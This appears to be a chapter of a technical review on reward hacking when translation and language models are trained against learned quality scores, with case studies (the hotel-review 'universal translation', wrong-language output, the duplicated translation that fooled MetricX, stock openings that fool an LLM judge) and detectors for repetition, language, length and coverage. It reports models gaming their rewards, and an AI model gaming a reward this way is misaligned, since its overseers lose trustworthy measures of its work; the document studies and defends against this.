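The paper illustrates the second step with a pair of outputs from the matching Japanese experiment. The source sentence was about technology and working from home. The trained model answered in English, "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. A Japanese translation from another run scored 0.40 and 0.69. The English copy therefore has the higher total, 1.56 to 1.09, although BLEURT alone would have ranked the translation higher. The copy scores well on readability because that score penalizes difficult Japanese words, and an English sentence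 contains none.

The readability score also had more influence than a plain sum suggests. Ichihara and colleagues trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method most of the recent studies below also use. GRPO samples several outputs for each source, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Outputs with a positive result become more probable. When the reward is a sum of uncorrelated scores, the correlation between one score and this result is $\sigma_i/\sigma$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that score and $\sigma$ that of the sum. If two scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the sum has $\sqrt{26}\approx 5.1$, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then depends almost entirely on the more variable score. When the researchers rescaled each score separately before adding them,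 only 5.6% of outputs were not in Chinese, even without a language penalty.

### One hotel review for a third of the test set

The best-known collapse of this kind is Yan and colleagues' English-German run, in which BLEURT rose while BLEU fell to near zero. It was one of a set of experiments that continued training ordinary models in six translation directions with MRT, using a different automatic score as the reward each time. After the BLEURT run, the model's most frequent output on the test set was a clumsy German hotel review that begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" ("location of the hotel was basically excellent") and goes on to praise the staff twice. The model produced this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version differing in one capital letter for another 386, which together make up 36% of its output.

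Yan and colleagues call such a sentence a universal translation, because BLEURT scores it highly whatever the reference translation is. They measured the loss of variety with the entropy of the outputs,

$$H=-\sum_{s} f_s\log_2 f_s$$

where $f_s$ is the share of the test set for which the model produced sentence $s$. The human translations have an entropy of 11.55 bits, which is $\log_2 3003$, so no two are alike. The trained model's outputs have 6.58 bits, as much as if it had used only 96 different sentences equally often.

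BARTScore, another score tested, rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. Training a German-English model on BARTScore produced lines that only repeated "Mallorca!". The two most frequent versions appeared 141 and 137 times. In a variant of the experiment, the model learned an ending it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

Yan and colleagues found many sentences similar to the hotel review in the training corpus, such as "The room was clean and comfortable. Staff friendly." A model can easily produce frequent sentences even when they are unrelated to the source, and high scores then train it to produce them more often. They suggest that BLEURT scores these sentences too generously because its own training data came from the same kind of text. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the reviews and training again. For "Mallorca!"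 they suggest instead that a score based on probability is higher for text that is easy to generate.

Hotel sentences were also common among the hallucinations of Guerreiro and colleagues' model, which was trained without a reward, so the subject of a bad output doesn't reveal its cause. Its frequency can help identify the cause. Hallucinations found in that model made up about 0.02% of its translations, while a single hotel review made up 36% after the BLEURT run. This comparison is rough because the two models translated in opposite directions and learned from different corpora. The proper baseline is Yan and colleagues' own starting model. They don't report how often it produced hotel reviews, but it could hardly have reached its BLEU score of 28.4 if a third of its output had been unrelated to the source.

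Changing the reward removed the repetition. Combining BLEURT with COMET, or with BERTScore, which matches the output's words to the reference translation's, returned the entropy to 11.55 bits. Mixing ordinary likelihood training into MRT also stopped the other scores from falling. These changes weaken the incentive without correcting the fault in BLEURT, so they do not show how BLEURT came to overrate the review.

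The fault also depended on the direction of translation. Training an English-to-Chinese model on BLEURT raised BLEURT by 29% and cut BLEU by 97%. In German-to-English training, BLEURT peaked after 100 steps with a gain of 0.4%, and BLEU fell by only 1.3%. A developer who had tested the reward only on translation into English would have thought it safe.

### Overlong and wrong-language output

BLEURT and BARTScore used a reference translation in these runs. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, used QE models, which don't need one, as rewards. In their training method, RAFT, the translation model generates eight translations of each source sentence, the QE model scores them, and the translation model then learns from the highest-scoring one by ordinary likelihood training. Each round uses 1,024 source sentences, and training lasts 10 or 20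 rounds.

COMET-QE-DA, a quality estimation (QE) model in the COMET family, produced the rewards reported for three English translations, or supposed translations, of a Chinese heading.

| Output | Error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:" | None | 2.84 |
| The same heading followed by five rules, including "Never drink alone" | Too long | 5.60 |
| "So trinkt man Red-Label-Whisky:" | German instead of English | 4.58 |

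With these three candidates, RAFT would train the model on the invented list. He et al. describe such scoring errors as rare, though one example isn't enough to tell how rare. The errors still had a large effect. Outputs of the wrong length or in the wrong language were infrequent through the early and middle rounds and then rose sharply.

With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, they tested two starting models on two groups of languages. In three of the four settings the reward rose while BLEURT fell, either from the start or after an initial improvement. The worst result came from NLLB-200 with 1.3 billion parameters, translating among English, Ukrainian and Czech. Its average BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. The average hides large differences between directions:

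| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after RAFT | COMET before | COMET after RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 71.1 | 64.7 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 71.2 | 73.6 |

For Czech to Ukrainian, COMET rose by 16.5 points, so a developer who relied on it would have recorded an improvement. But chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters, fell from 25.7 to 10.3. When He and colleagues read the outputs, they found severe wrong-language errors. They suspect that COMET and the related QE model have the same weakness.

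They then removed the incentive by excluding any candidate in the wrong language or of an unusual length for its source. Average BLEURT rose to 65.9, compared with 59.4 for the starting model. The pattern was nearly the same with UniTE, a QE model from another family. BLEURT fell to 39.4 under the plain reward and rose to 65.8 with the exclusions. This is strong evidence that the two kinds of error caused the collapse, although the experiment does not separate their effects.

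The exclusions did not help everywhere. When NLLB-200 translated among English, German and Chinese with UniTE as the reward, training lowered its BLEURT score from 61.2 to 61.0 without the exclusions and to 60.5 with them. He et al. suspect that UniTE also overrated other kinds of errors, such as hallucinations of normal length and in the right language. Professional translators also compared a LLaMA-2 model trained with the exclusions with its starting model, and rated the trained model's output as good or better in 92.5% of cases for English to Chinese and 87.3% for Chinese to English.

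### How a rare failure takes over

A short calculation shows how quickly selection can spread an occasional error. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's samples are failures and that a failure always receives the highest reward in its group. A sound translation then wins best-of-8 selection only if all eight samples are sound, which has probability $(1-p)^8$. If the model learns to reproduce exactly the share of failures among the selected outputs, then

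$$p_{t+1}=1-(1-p_t)^8,\qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_t=1-(1-p_0)^{8^t}$$

where $p_t$ is the share after $t$ rounds. The table starts from two rates, 1% and the 0.02% known from Guerreiro and colleagues' ordinary model.

| Rounds of selection | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 47% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 99% | 9.7% |
| 4 | Nearly 100% | 56% |

A failure fifty times rarer is less than two rounds behind.

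The calculation makes four assumptions:

- The eight samples are independent.
- Every source sentence carries the same risk of failure.
- The failure beats every sound translation.
- The model applies what it learned from the selected examples fully to new sentences.

Real training is slower, mainly because the last two do not hold. If the model moves only a tenth of the way towards the selected share in each round, a failure that starts at 1% reaches 11% after five rounds and 41% after ten. Its share grows slowly at first and then quickly, much like the late surge that He and colleagues observed, so a check in the first few rounds could miss the problem.

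Whether selection spreads failures depends on how the reward scores them. If failures score no better and no worse than other outputs, selection leaves their share at $p$ on average. If the developer excludes them, a failure is selected only when all eight samples are failures. When half of all samples are failures, that happens for $0.5^8$, or 0.4%, of sources. If $p_0$ is zero, it stays at zero, because selection can only spread outputs that the model already produces. A faulty reward therefore amplifies the rare copies and hallucinations left by ordinary training.

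### Repairing a reward one fault at a time

Liu and colleagues measured the largest rise in wrong-language output. Their paraphrase and Korean examples appear in the first table of this reference. They trained LLaMAX3-8B, a language model adapted for translation between many languages, with GRPO and eight samples per source. When the MetricX QE score was the only reward, wrong-language output rose despite a drift penalty with a weight of 0.01.

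They repaired the reward in two stages. First they gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible score, −25. Then they added a word-alignment score, which pairs words of similar meaning in the source and the output and falls when words in either one have no counterpart in the other. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover all the outputs tested, and the rest cover translation out of seven languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU for many languages. xCOMET is a learned score that here gives wrong-language output the minimum.

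| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| QE only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| QE and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| QE, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The human translations averaged 62.0 tokens.

The language check alone removed the wrong-language output, so the case passes the third step of the test. It also passes the first, but the evidence for the second is weaker. Liu and colleagues print failed outputs that scored between −3.08 and −2.05, where 0 is perfect, but no correct translation for comparison. They do report that a QE model gives a perfect score to an exact copy of the source, so no correct translation can score higher.

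The third row is harder to interpret. With the language check, xCOMET rose above the starting model's level, but spBLEU fell below it. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-translation, meaning content added to the translation. One such output ends with an invented remark about athletes concentrating on their training, and it had the best MetricX score of the failures they print. But the starting model's outputs were even longer on average, at 83.0 tokens against 79.1, so the average length is not evidence that this reward made over-translation worse. Adding word alignment brought the length close to that of the human translations and raised spBLEU above its starting value.

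Human judges supported the final result. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's in 42% of cases and rated the two equal in 34%. For English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model's in 51% and rated the two equal in 39%.

A model can also raise the word-alignment score by leaving source words untranslated, because a copied word matches itself perfectly. In preliminary experiments, Liu and colleagues found that this could produce sentences in mixed languages, which their language identifier did not reliably catch. They added a second tool that finds the foreign passages and hides them before scoring. The weight of the alignment score also mattered, since raising it from 20 to 25 cut spBLEU on the validation data from 19.71 to 16.66.

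The strangest failure came from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, trained on a QE score alone. In every case, it wrote a Chinese translation, then the words "Chinese translation:", then the same translation again. Liu and colleagues explain that MetricX receives all its inputs as one continuous text, so it treated the second copy as a reference translation, which the first copy matched exactly. In their example, the translation never mentions gymnastics, the subject of the source sentence, yet it scored −2.91. The larger models they trained did not do this. A developer could not have predicted this failure from a list of ordinary translation errors, because it exploits the way the scoring software processes its input.

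### Why learned rewards contain such errors

A learned reward can agree well with human judges on a test set and still have faults like these. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, describe three ways this happens: mistakes in the human labels, accidental patterns in correct labels, and kinds of output missing from the labelled data. They demonstrate all three with Sudoku, where a program can check every answer, and the last two also with translation.

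To study labelling mistakes, the researchers trained a reward model on a million Sudoku grids, half of them valid. The grids labelled valid included 500 invalid ones, 0.05% of the total, and these were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The reward model classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but when they gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. They then used this reward model to train a second model to complete partly filled grids. The average reward rose above 0.8 and about 85% of the completed grids ended in 7, but fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained on the same examples without a reward had completed 74.7% correctly.

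A learned reward can favor accidental patterns in its training data even when the annotations contain no mistakes. Pang and colleagues trained a reward on Chinese-English translations in which experts had marked the wrong words. The experts had marked ellipses ("...") as correct 98.3% of the time, presumably because there is little to get wrong about one. When a translation model was trained on this reward, the share of its translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before. In another run, the model began to overuse the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the data but was marked correct about 95% of the time. In one reference translation, 66 countries and regions "have reported the evidence" of Zika transmission, but the model wrote that they "have been able to conduct the evidence".

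Gaps in the metrics' training data help explain the wrong-language failures, since the human raters mostly saw ordinary machine translations. Pang and colleagues found a similar gap for repetition. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations used to train BLEURT were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. For long source sentences, BLEURT gave highly repetitive outputs an average score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for outputs with little repetition. Training a German-English model against a small version of BLEURT raised its test score from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long sentences became more and more repetitive. Yan and colleagues saw no collapse in German-English translation, but a mild failure confined to long sentences would barely change the average over a whole test set.

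Repetition also appears when the trained model is not a translator. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) describes a model trained to write sentences that translation systems handle badly. After 1,500 steps it wrote "This is the year that the Guinness mystique goes flat. Bottoms up to that!" By step 3,000 it had stopped writing sentences and produced "High-five" seven times in a row.

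Some errors in learned scores are systematic enough to measure before training. *Penalizing Length* (2025) compares translations of equal quality but different lengths and finds that QE models increasingly underrate translations as they get longer. In the whisky example, by contrast, the longest output scored best. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns sound translations of long texts and the second an invented addition to a short one. A developer therefore cannot assume which way a reward's length error will push the model, and has to score test cases of both kinds.

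Pang and colleagues see no complete remedy. A drift penalty keeps the model near outputs that the reward can score reliably, but it also limits real improvement, and in their experiments repetition remained a problem even with a large penalty. They consider it effective to retrain the reward on new human ratings of the model's latest outputs, since this corrects the errors that training has begun to exploit, but for translation this means paying bilingual raters in every round.

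### Runs with little or no exploitation

Training on a learned score doesn't always end in collapse. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the runs on COMET, UniTE and BERTScore produced no universal translations. He and colleagues found no overoptimisation in one of their four COMET-QE-DA settings. When they trained LLaMA-2 with this reward on the same Ukrainian and Czech directions where NLLB-200 had collapsed, BLEURT rose from 58.6 to 69.6, and excluding bad candidates made almost no difference (69.5). The reward and the languages were the same, so the outcome must also depend on the starting model and how it was trained. The runs also differed in learning rate and number of rounds, so the exact reason is unclear.

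The results of Ichihara and colleagues' Japanese experiments also depended on the starting model. Training with the same reward and plain GRPO lowered BLEURT scores for all three models tested. But GPT-4o-mini, prompted to consider both accuracy and readability, chose the trained version in 66% of comparisons for Sarashina, a Japanese model, and in 35.6% for Llama. A fall in one score can therefore be an acceptable loss in exchange for readability or a sign of exploitation, and telling which requires a separate judgement of the outputs.

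Two recent studies trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on QE or COMET rewards and reached different conclusions. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used COMET-Kiwi as the only measure of quality, with no drift penalty. The table shows its English-Chinese results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | BLEU | COMET-Kiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
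| COMET-Kiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| BLEU plus COMET-Kiwi | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |

BLEU rose by more than eight points, although it was not part of the COMET-Kiwi reward. Copying the source or writing in the wrong language could not have produced that gain. But the starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so some of the gain may come from learning to give a translation when asked. The run was also short, a single pass through 13,130 examples. A longer run might not have ended as well, given the late surge in He and colleagues' experiments.

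Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, report that training on COMET or COMET-Kiwi alone kept the reward high while BLEU fell rapidly. They say the model had begun to paraphrase vaguely or copy words from the source. Their evidence for this is less clear, because a good paraphrase can have a low BLEU score, they give no count of copied words, and they write in the caption to the same training curves that translation quality improved under every reward. When they added BLEU to COMET in the reward, both scores rose together.

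Both studies therefore favour a reward that combines BLEU with the learned quality score, as Yan and colleagues did in 2023. Including BLEU lowers the reward for copied source text and text in the wrong language, which is consistent with the fall in hallucinations after MRT on BLEU. However, BLEU requires human translations of the training sentences. Liu and colleagues worked with languages that have hardly any such translations, so they used separate checks on language and coverage instead.

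## Checks on the output text: repetition, language, length and coverage

The detectors that need the least compute use only the source and the output. A developer can therefore run them on every output of both the starting model and the trained one. They count repeated phrases, identify the language, compare lengths or match source words to output words, but none of them measures translation quality. Each detects a particular kind of failure and misses most others.

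### Repeated phrases within an output

The standard test for oscillation is the top n-gram count. An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. For a text $z$, let $c_n(z)$ be the number of times its most frequent n-gram occurs. The check flags an output $y$ for a source $x$ if

$$c_n(y)-c_n(x)\ge t$$

Raunak and colleagues used $n=4$ and $t=2$. One of their models translated a German sentence about producing 30 million pizzas into text about the United States. The output contains "has been in the past two decades", "has been in the same position" and "has been in the united states". The sequence "has been in the" occurs three times, and no four-word sequence in the source occurs more than once, so the difference is 2 and the check flags the output.

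Subtracting the source count keeps the check from flagging correct repetition. The translation of "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" repeats exactly as much as its source, so the difference is zero.

The check misses short loops. In "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia", the most frequent four-word sequence occurs twice, so the difference is only 1. For the same reason, the check misses the output that states twice that Murnau was born in Murnau. It also misses a complete translation written out twice, which Liu and colleagues' smallest model learned to produce, unless the translation already repeats a phrase within itself.

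Setting $t=1$ would catch all three but would also flag good translations. If a German text has "in der Europäischen Union" in one place and "in der EU" in another, a translator may reasonably write "in the European Union" both times.

On the 2022 German-English data, Guerreiro and colleagues found that the check flagged 32 outputs. All 32 were oscillatory hallucinations, but annotators had found 86 such hallucinations in the data, so precision was 100% and recall 37%. A rise in flagged outputs after training is therefore good evidence of more repetition. Repetition may also increase without a rise in flagged outputs, because the check can miss short loops.

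### The same output for different sources

Fully detached output often consists of a stock sentence that the model produces for many unrelated sources. To find such sentences, a developer translates a set $D$ of distinct source sentences and counts, for each output $y$,

$$m(y)=\left|\{x\in D:\ \hat{y}(x)=y\}\right|$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's translation of $x$. The check flags $y$ if $m(y)$ is at least 2. Exact matching would treat the two versions of the hotel review from Yan and colleagues' BLEURT run as separate outputs, because they differ in one capital letter. Converting everything to lower case first gives a single output with $m=1{,}075$.

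The check did badly on the 2022 data, where it flagged 47 outputs:

| Annotators' label | Flagged by the repeated-output check | All annotated |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 2,048 |
| Translation error, not a hallucination | 19 | 1,073 |
| Oscillatory hallucination | 2 | 86 |
| Strongly detached hallucination | 1 | 90 |
| Fully detached hallucination | 7 | 118 |

The 18 correct translations are to be expected, since two sources with the same meaning can have the same translation. "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" both become "Thank you very much". Checking whether the sources resemble each other would remove many of these false alarms.

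The 7 fully detached outputs are harder to explain. The 118 fully detached hallucinations contained only 44 distinct texts, so at least 75 of them shared their wording with another. A simple search for duplicates should have found these if their sources differed. The shortfall probably arose because Guerreiro and colleagues followed earlier practice and checked only the 1% of translations with the lowest quality scores. The reference-free quality model in their study missed almost all fully detached hallucinations, so filtering by such scores would have excluded most of them before the search.

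A developer comparing two models doesn't need the filter. They can look at how $m$ changes for the most frequent outputs, and reading the top twenty takes only a few minutes. Common phrases will have similar counts in both models, whereas a universal translation will appear only after training or become far more frequent.

### Identifying the language

Copying and off-target output both leave the text in the wrong language, so a language identifier can find them. Most current identifiers use fastText, an open-source text classifier. It represents each word $w_t$ by a vector $e(w_t)$, built largely from the short letter sequences in the word, and averages the vectors of all $T$ words. The probability of language $l$ is

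$$P(l\mid y)=\frac{\exp(b_l\cdot\bar{e})}{\sum_{l'}\exp(b_{l'}\cdot\bar{e})},\qquad \bar{e}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e(w_t)$$

where $b_l$ is a learned vector for the language. The identifier returns the most probable language, or "undetermined" if no probability reaches a threshold $\theta$.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LCS*, turn these labels into a rate for each language $\ell$ over $N$ outputs:

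$$\text{Rate}(\ell)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{lang}(y^{(i)})=\ell\right]$$

Reporting the rates for the source language and for English separately, as they did, is useful because the same overall failure rate can have different causes. They trained models on OPUS-100, which pairs English with about a hundred other languages, and tested them on language pairs absent from training. They put the language tag either before the source sentence or before the output.

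| Position of the tag | Training data | Requested language | Source language | English | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the source | Raw | 44.4% | 38.7% | 3.6% | 13.3% |
| Before the output | Raw | 14.1% | 0.4% | 72.5% | 13.0% |
| Before the source | Cleaned | 81.6% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Before the output | Cleaned | 28.8% | 0.4% | 57.6% | 13.3% |

When translating the German question "Wie sind sie durch die Sicherheitskontrolle gekommen?" into French, one kind of model returned the German unchanged and another wrote the English "How'd they get through the security?" Removing training pairs with targets in the wrong language nearly eliminated copying, but most of the unwanted English remained. A single off-target rate would not have shown this difference because it counts both errors together.

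Sun and colleagues also applied a language identifier designed for short texts to successive stretches of five words. With the tag before the output, accuracy fell by about 20% from the start of the output to the end, while the share of English rose by a similar amount. Some outputs therefore start in the requested language and switch later, which a single label for the whole sentence can miss.

The language identifier also makes mistakes, and a developer can estimate how many by running it on human translations. Yang, Eriguchi and colleagues (2021) did this with fastText in *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization*. For translation out of English on news text, fastText classified 1.06% of their ordinary model's outputs as off-target, but also 0.81% of the human translations, a difference of only 0.25 percentage points.

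On the noisier OPUS-100 data, it flagged 4.85% of the reference translations as off-target. Some of these may be in the wrong language, since the data come from web crawls. Training changes cut the models' flagged rate from 65.8% to 4.7%, which is no higher than the rate for the references and so is not evidence of a remaining problem.

#### Languages with little text

The main advance in language identification since 2021 has been wider coverage. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a fastText identifier for 1,665 languages, and a 2024 version has more than 2,000 labels. An identifier can't return a language it doesn't cover and will usually return a related one instead, so a correct translation into an unsupported language will look off-target.

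The accuracy of language identifiers has not kept up with the number of languages they cover. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had volunteers, mostly native speakers, label web text in 109 language varieties. They then compared eight identifiers by $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. GlotLID did best on the 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, scoring 91.6 out of 100 across all test sets combined. But for the languages it covers, it averaged 96.5 on FLORES+, a set of professional translations, and 68.6 on the new web text. No identifier scored above 75 on every test set.

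Machine translations of clean sentences resemble FLORES+ more than they resemble web pages, so 68.6 is probably an underestimate for this use. The high score may be an overestimate, because for many smaller languages GlotLID was trained mainly on religious texts, and a translated football report contains very different words.

Using a general language model instead did not solve the problem. On a smaller sample, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored nearly as high as GlotLID on the 76 shared languages (91.8 against 93.5) but far lower on African languages (66.6 against 90.6).

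These errors are particularly harmful when the check is part of the reward, because training penalizes correct translations into a language that the identifier confuses with a similar one. A monitor can reduce the confusion by limiting the identifier to plausible languages, such as the requested language, the source language and English. But it will then miss output in any other language, like the Korean translation that Liu and colleagues' model produced instead of Chinese.

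#### Short and mixed text

Language identification is less reliable on short outputs because they contain few letter sequences, many of which occur in several languages. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) reports that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. It labelled the English fragment "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. For outputs of one or two words, "undetermined" is often the only safe label, and a developer should count these outputs separately.

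Mixed-language text causes a different problem because the formula averages word scores. Suppose a ten-word output has eight German words and two English ones, and each word scores 5 for its own language and 0 for the other. The averages are 4 for German and 1 for English, so the identifier gives German a probability of $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%, although a fifth of the text is English.

Yang and colleagues tested this on human translations by replacing some of the tokens with random ones from other languages. With 20% replaced, fastText classified only about 4% of the sentences as off-target. They describe this as robustness to noise, which is accurate if the aim is to find the main language. But if fastText is used to look for untranslated words, nearly all the damaged sentences pass.

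Reporting the second most probable language does not help much. Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024), in *MaskLID*, give the example of a Turkish sentence that ends with the English words "falling in love at a coffee shop". The identifier's first five guesses were Turkish, North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Tosk Albanian, and English came fifteenth. Turkish words also raise the scores of related languages. MaskLID removes those words and asks again:

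1. Identify the main language of the whole text.
2. Score every word separately for every language, and remove the words for which the main language is among the top few.
3. If enough text remains, return to step 1 with what is left. Otherwise stop, and report all the languages found.

With most of the Turkish removed, the identifier gave English a probability of 0.9999. On 333 mixed Turkish-English sentences, MaskLID raised the number for which GlotLID found exactly the right two languages from 4 to 91, which still leaves 73% wrong. Single foreign words are a major source of the remaining errors because they are too short to pass step 3. Lowering the minimum length finds more of them but also produces more false alarms on text in one language.

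Radoła and colleagues trace many of MaskLID's errors to step 2, which relies on GlotLID's inaccurate scores for single words. They trained a new identifier, LiteLID-v2, on isolated words as well as sentences, and it assigned the correct language of a single word an average probability of 0.50. The table shows how often each method found exactly the right set of languages in 500 mixed-language sentences and 500 single-language sentences.

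| Method | Mixed sentences | Single-language sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GlotLID, most probable language | 0% | 98% |
| GlotLID, two most probable languages | 22% | 0% |
| GlotLID with MaskLID, minimum length 5 | 31% | 69% |
| GlotLID with MaskLID, minimum length 20 | 23% | 83% |
| LiteLID-v2 with MaskLID, minimum length 5 | 39% | 96% |

The new identifier covers only 125 languages, all in Latin script. They also replaced MaskLID's step-by-step removal, which cannot correct an early mistake, with a search over all the words at once. In simplified form, it maximises

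$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{l,t}c_{l,t}\,a_{l,t}-K\,U$$

where $c_{l,t}$ is the score of word $t$ for language $l$, $a_{l,t}$ is 1 if the search assigns the word to that language and 0 otherwise, $U$ is the number of languages used, and $K$ is a penalty for each. A foreign word then counts as a second language only if its score outweighs the penalty.

The language check in Liu and colleagues' repaired reward uses GlotLID and MaskLID. Given the results in the table, some mixed-language output probably still passed.

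### Length

A translation should be roughly as long as its source, after allowing for the two languages. The check computes

$$\rho(x,y)=\frac{|y|}{|x|}$$

where the bars stand for length in words, characters or tokens, and flags the output if $\rho$ lies outside an accepted interval. A developer can take the interval from human translations in the same direction, for example by excluding the shortest and longest 1%.

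Suppose the accepted length ratio for German to English is 0.7 to 1.5, counted in words. The sentence about moving into the rooms and opening the windows has 11 German words. Its human translation has 16, a ratio of 1.45, and passes. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" has 7, a ratio of 0.64, and fails. But the hotel sentence that replaced the complaint about Stockholm's fares has 14 words for a source of 13, so it passes with a ratio of 1.08 although its content is wrong. The length check catches large omissions, long additions and runaway repetition, but it catches other detached output only by chance. It also catches most translations written out twice, which the n-gram check misses.

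The length-ratio check is least reliable on short texts. A two-word heading may need five words in another language, so the interval should be wider for short sources. The check also detects only large additions, because an invented four-word clause in a thirty-word sentence changes the ratio by little more than ordinary differences in style do.

The average length can look normal when one output is half the proper length and another is one and a half times the proper length, so the share of outputs outside the interval is more informative than the mean. A change of language can also distort the average. When Liu and colleagues trained on a QE reward alone, the average number of tokens fell by about half. Nearly all the outputs were by then in the wrong language, and tokenizers split some languages into many more pieces than others, so the drop may not mean that the outputs omitted content.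 The length check should therefore cover only outputs that have passed the language check.

### Coverage

The word-alignment score that Liu and colleagues added to their reward gives a more direct test for omissions and additions. To find the matching words, they obtain a vector for every token from a multilingual embedding model and calculate how strongly each source token matches each output token, and the reverse. They accept a pair if both values exceed 0.001. With $A$ as the set of accepted pairs, $m$ as the length of the source and $n$ as the length of the output, the score is

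$$P=\frac{|A|}{n},\qquad R=\frac{|A|}{m},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2|A|}{m+n}$$

Added content lowers the precision $P$, and omitted content lowers the recall $R$. The next table applies the formula to the German sentence "Tickets für Busse und die U-Bahn ist zu teuer, vor allem in Stockholm", which has 13 words. The words were paired by hand, one to one, so an automatic aligner would give somewhat different figures.

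| Output | Words | Pairs | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bus and metro fares cost too much, above all in Stockholm" | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| The same, followed by "so many residents now go to work by bicycle" | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| "Fares cost too much" | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| The hotel sentence | 14 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| The German source, copied | 13 | 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

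The coverage score separates the good translation from the addition, the omission and the detached output, including the hotel sentence that passed the length check. But the copied source scores highest, so coverage is unreliable without a language check.

The score also ignores how the words relate to one another. If the first translation ended in "cost too little", it would lose at most one pair and still score at least 0.75. A free translation of an idiom can score much lower, because few of its words have direct counterparts.

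As written, the formula can also reward repetition, because it counts pairs and one source token can belong to several. If the good translation appeared twice and both copies matched the source, there would be 20 pairs for an output of 22 words. The $F_1$ would be $40/35$, or 1.14, higher than for the single translation. The average length of Liu and colleagues' trained outputs shows no sign that their model learned to repeat translations. A developer who uses the score as a reward could remove this incentive by counting each source token only once.

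### The same checks on general language models

Unlike a source sentence, a chat prompt does not determine the length or wording of the response. Checks that compare the output with its source therefore need another baseline, and the most useful is the starting model's response to the same prompt.

#### Repetition and stock phrases

Within a single response, the top n-gram count still finds loops, but it also flags song refrains, tables, program code and lists whose entries begin alike. The prompt seldom contains the same repetition, so subtracting its count doesn't remove these false alarms. Comparing the trained and starting models' responses to the same prompts removes many of them, since both models will usually write a refrain when asked for a song.

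The repeated-output check needs more adaptation. Chat responses are long, and two of them are rarely identical even when they share most of their phrases, so exact matching is useful only after a severe collapse. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a collapse in a model that was rewarded when another language model judged that its response agreed with a reference answer. The trained model's responses shrank to short stock openings that announced a solution without giving one, and the judge accepted them. This closely resembles a universal translation, because a fixed text earned the reward whatever the question.

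Milder cases appear as phrases inside otherwise different responses. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list the surface patterns that models exploit when developers train them on learned rewards. These include response length, markdown formatting, emojis and certain n-grams. They take the list from research published in 2023 and do not measure how often each pattern occurs. To look for such phrases, a developer can calculate, for every phrase $g$,

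$$\Delta(g)=f_{\text{trained}}(g)-f_{\text{start}}(g)$$

where $f(g)$ is the share of responses that contain $g$. If a compliment to the user opens 30 of 1,000 responses before training and 420 afterwards, $\Delta$ is 0.39. Pang and colleagues' translation model, which learned to put an ellipsis in most of its output, would have stood out in the same way. Among millions of phrases some will rise by chance, so the developer should find candidates on one half of the prompts and confirm them on the other.

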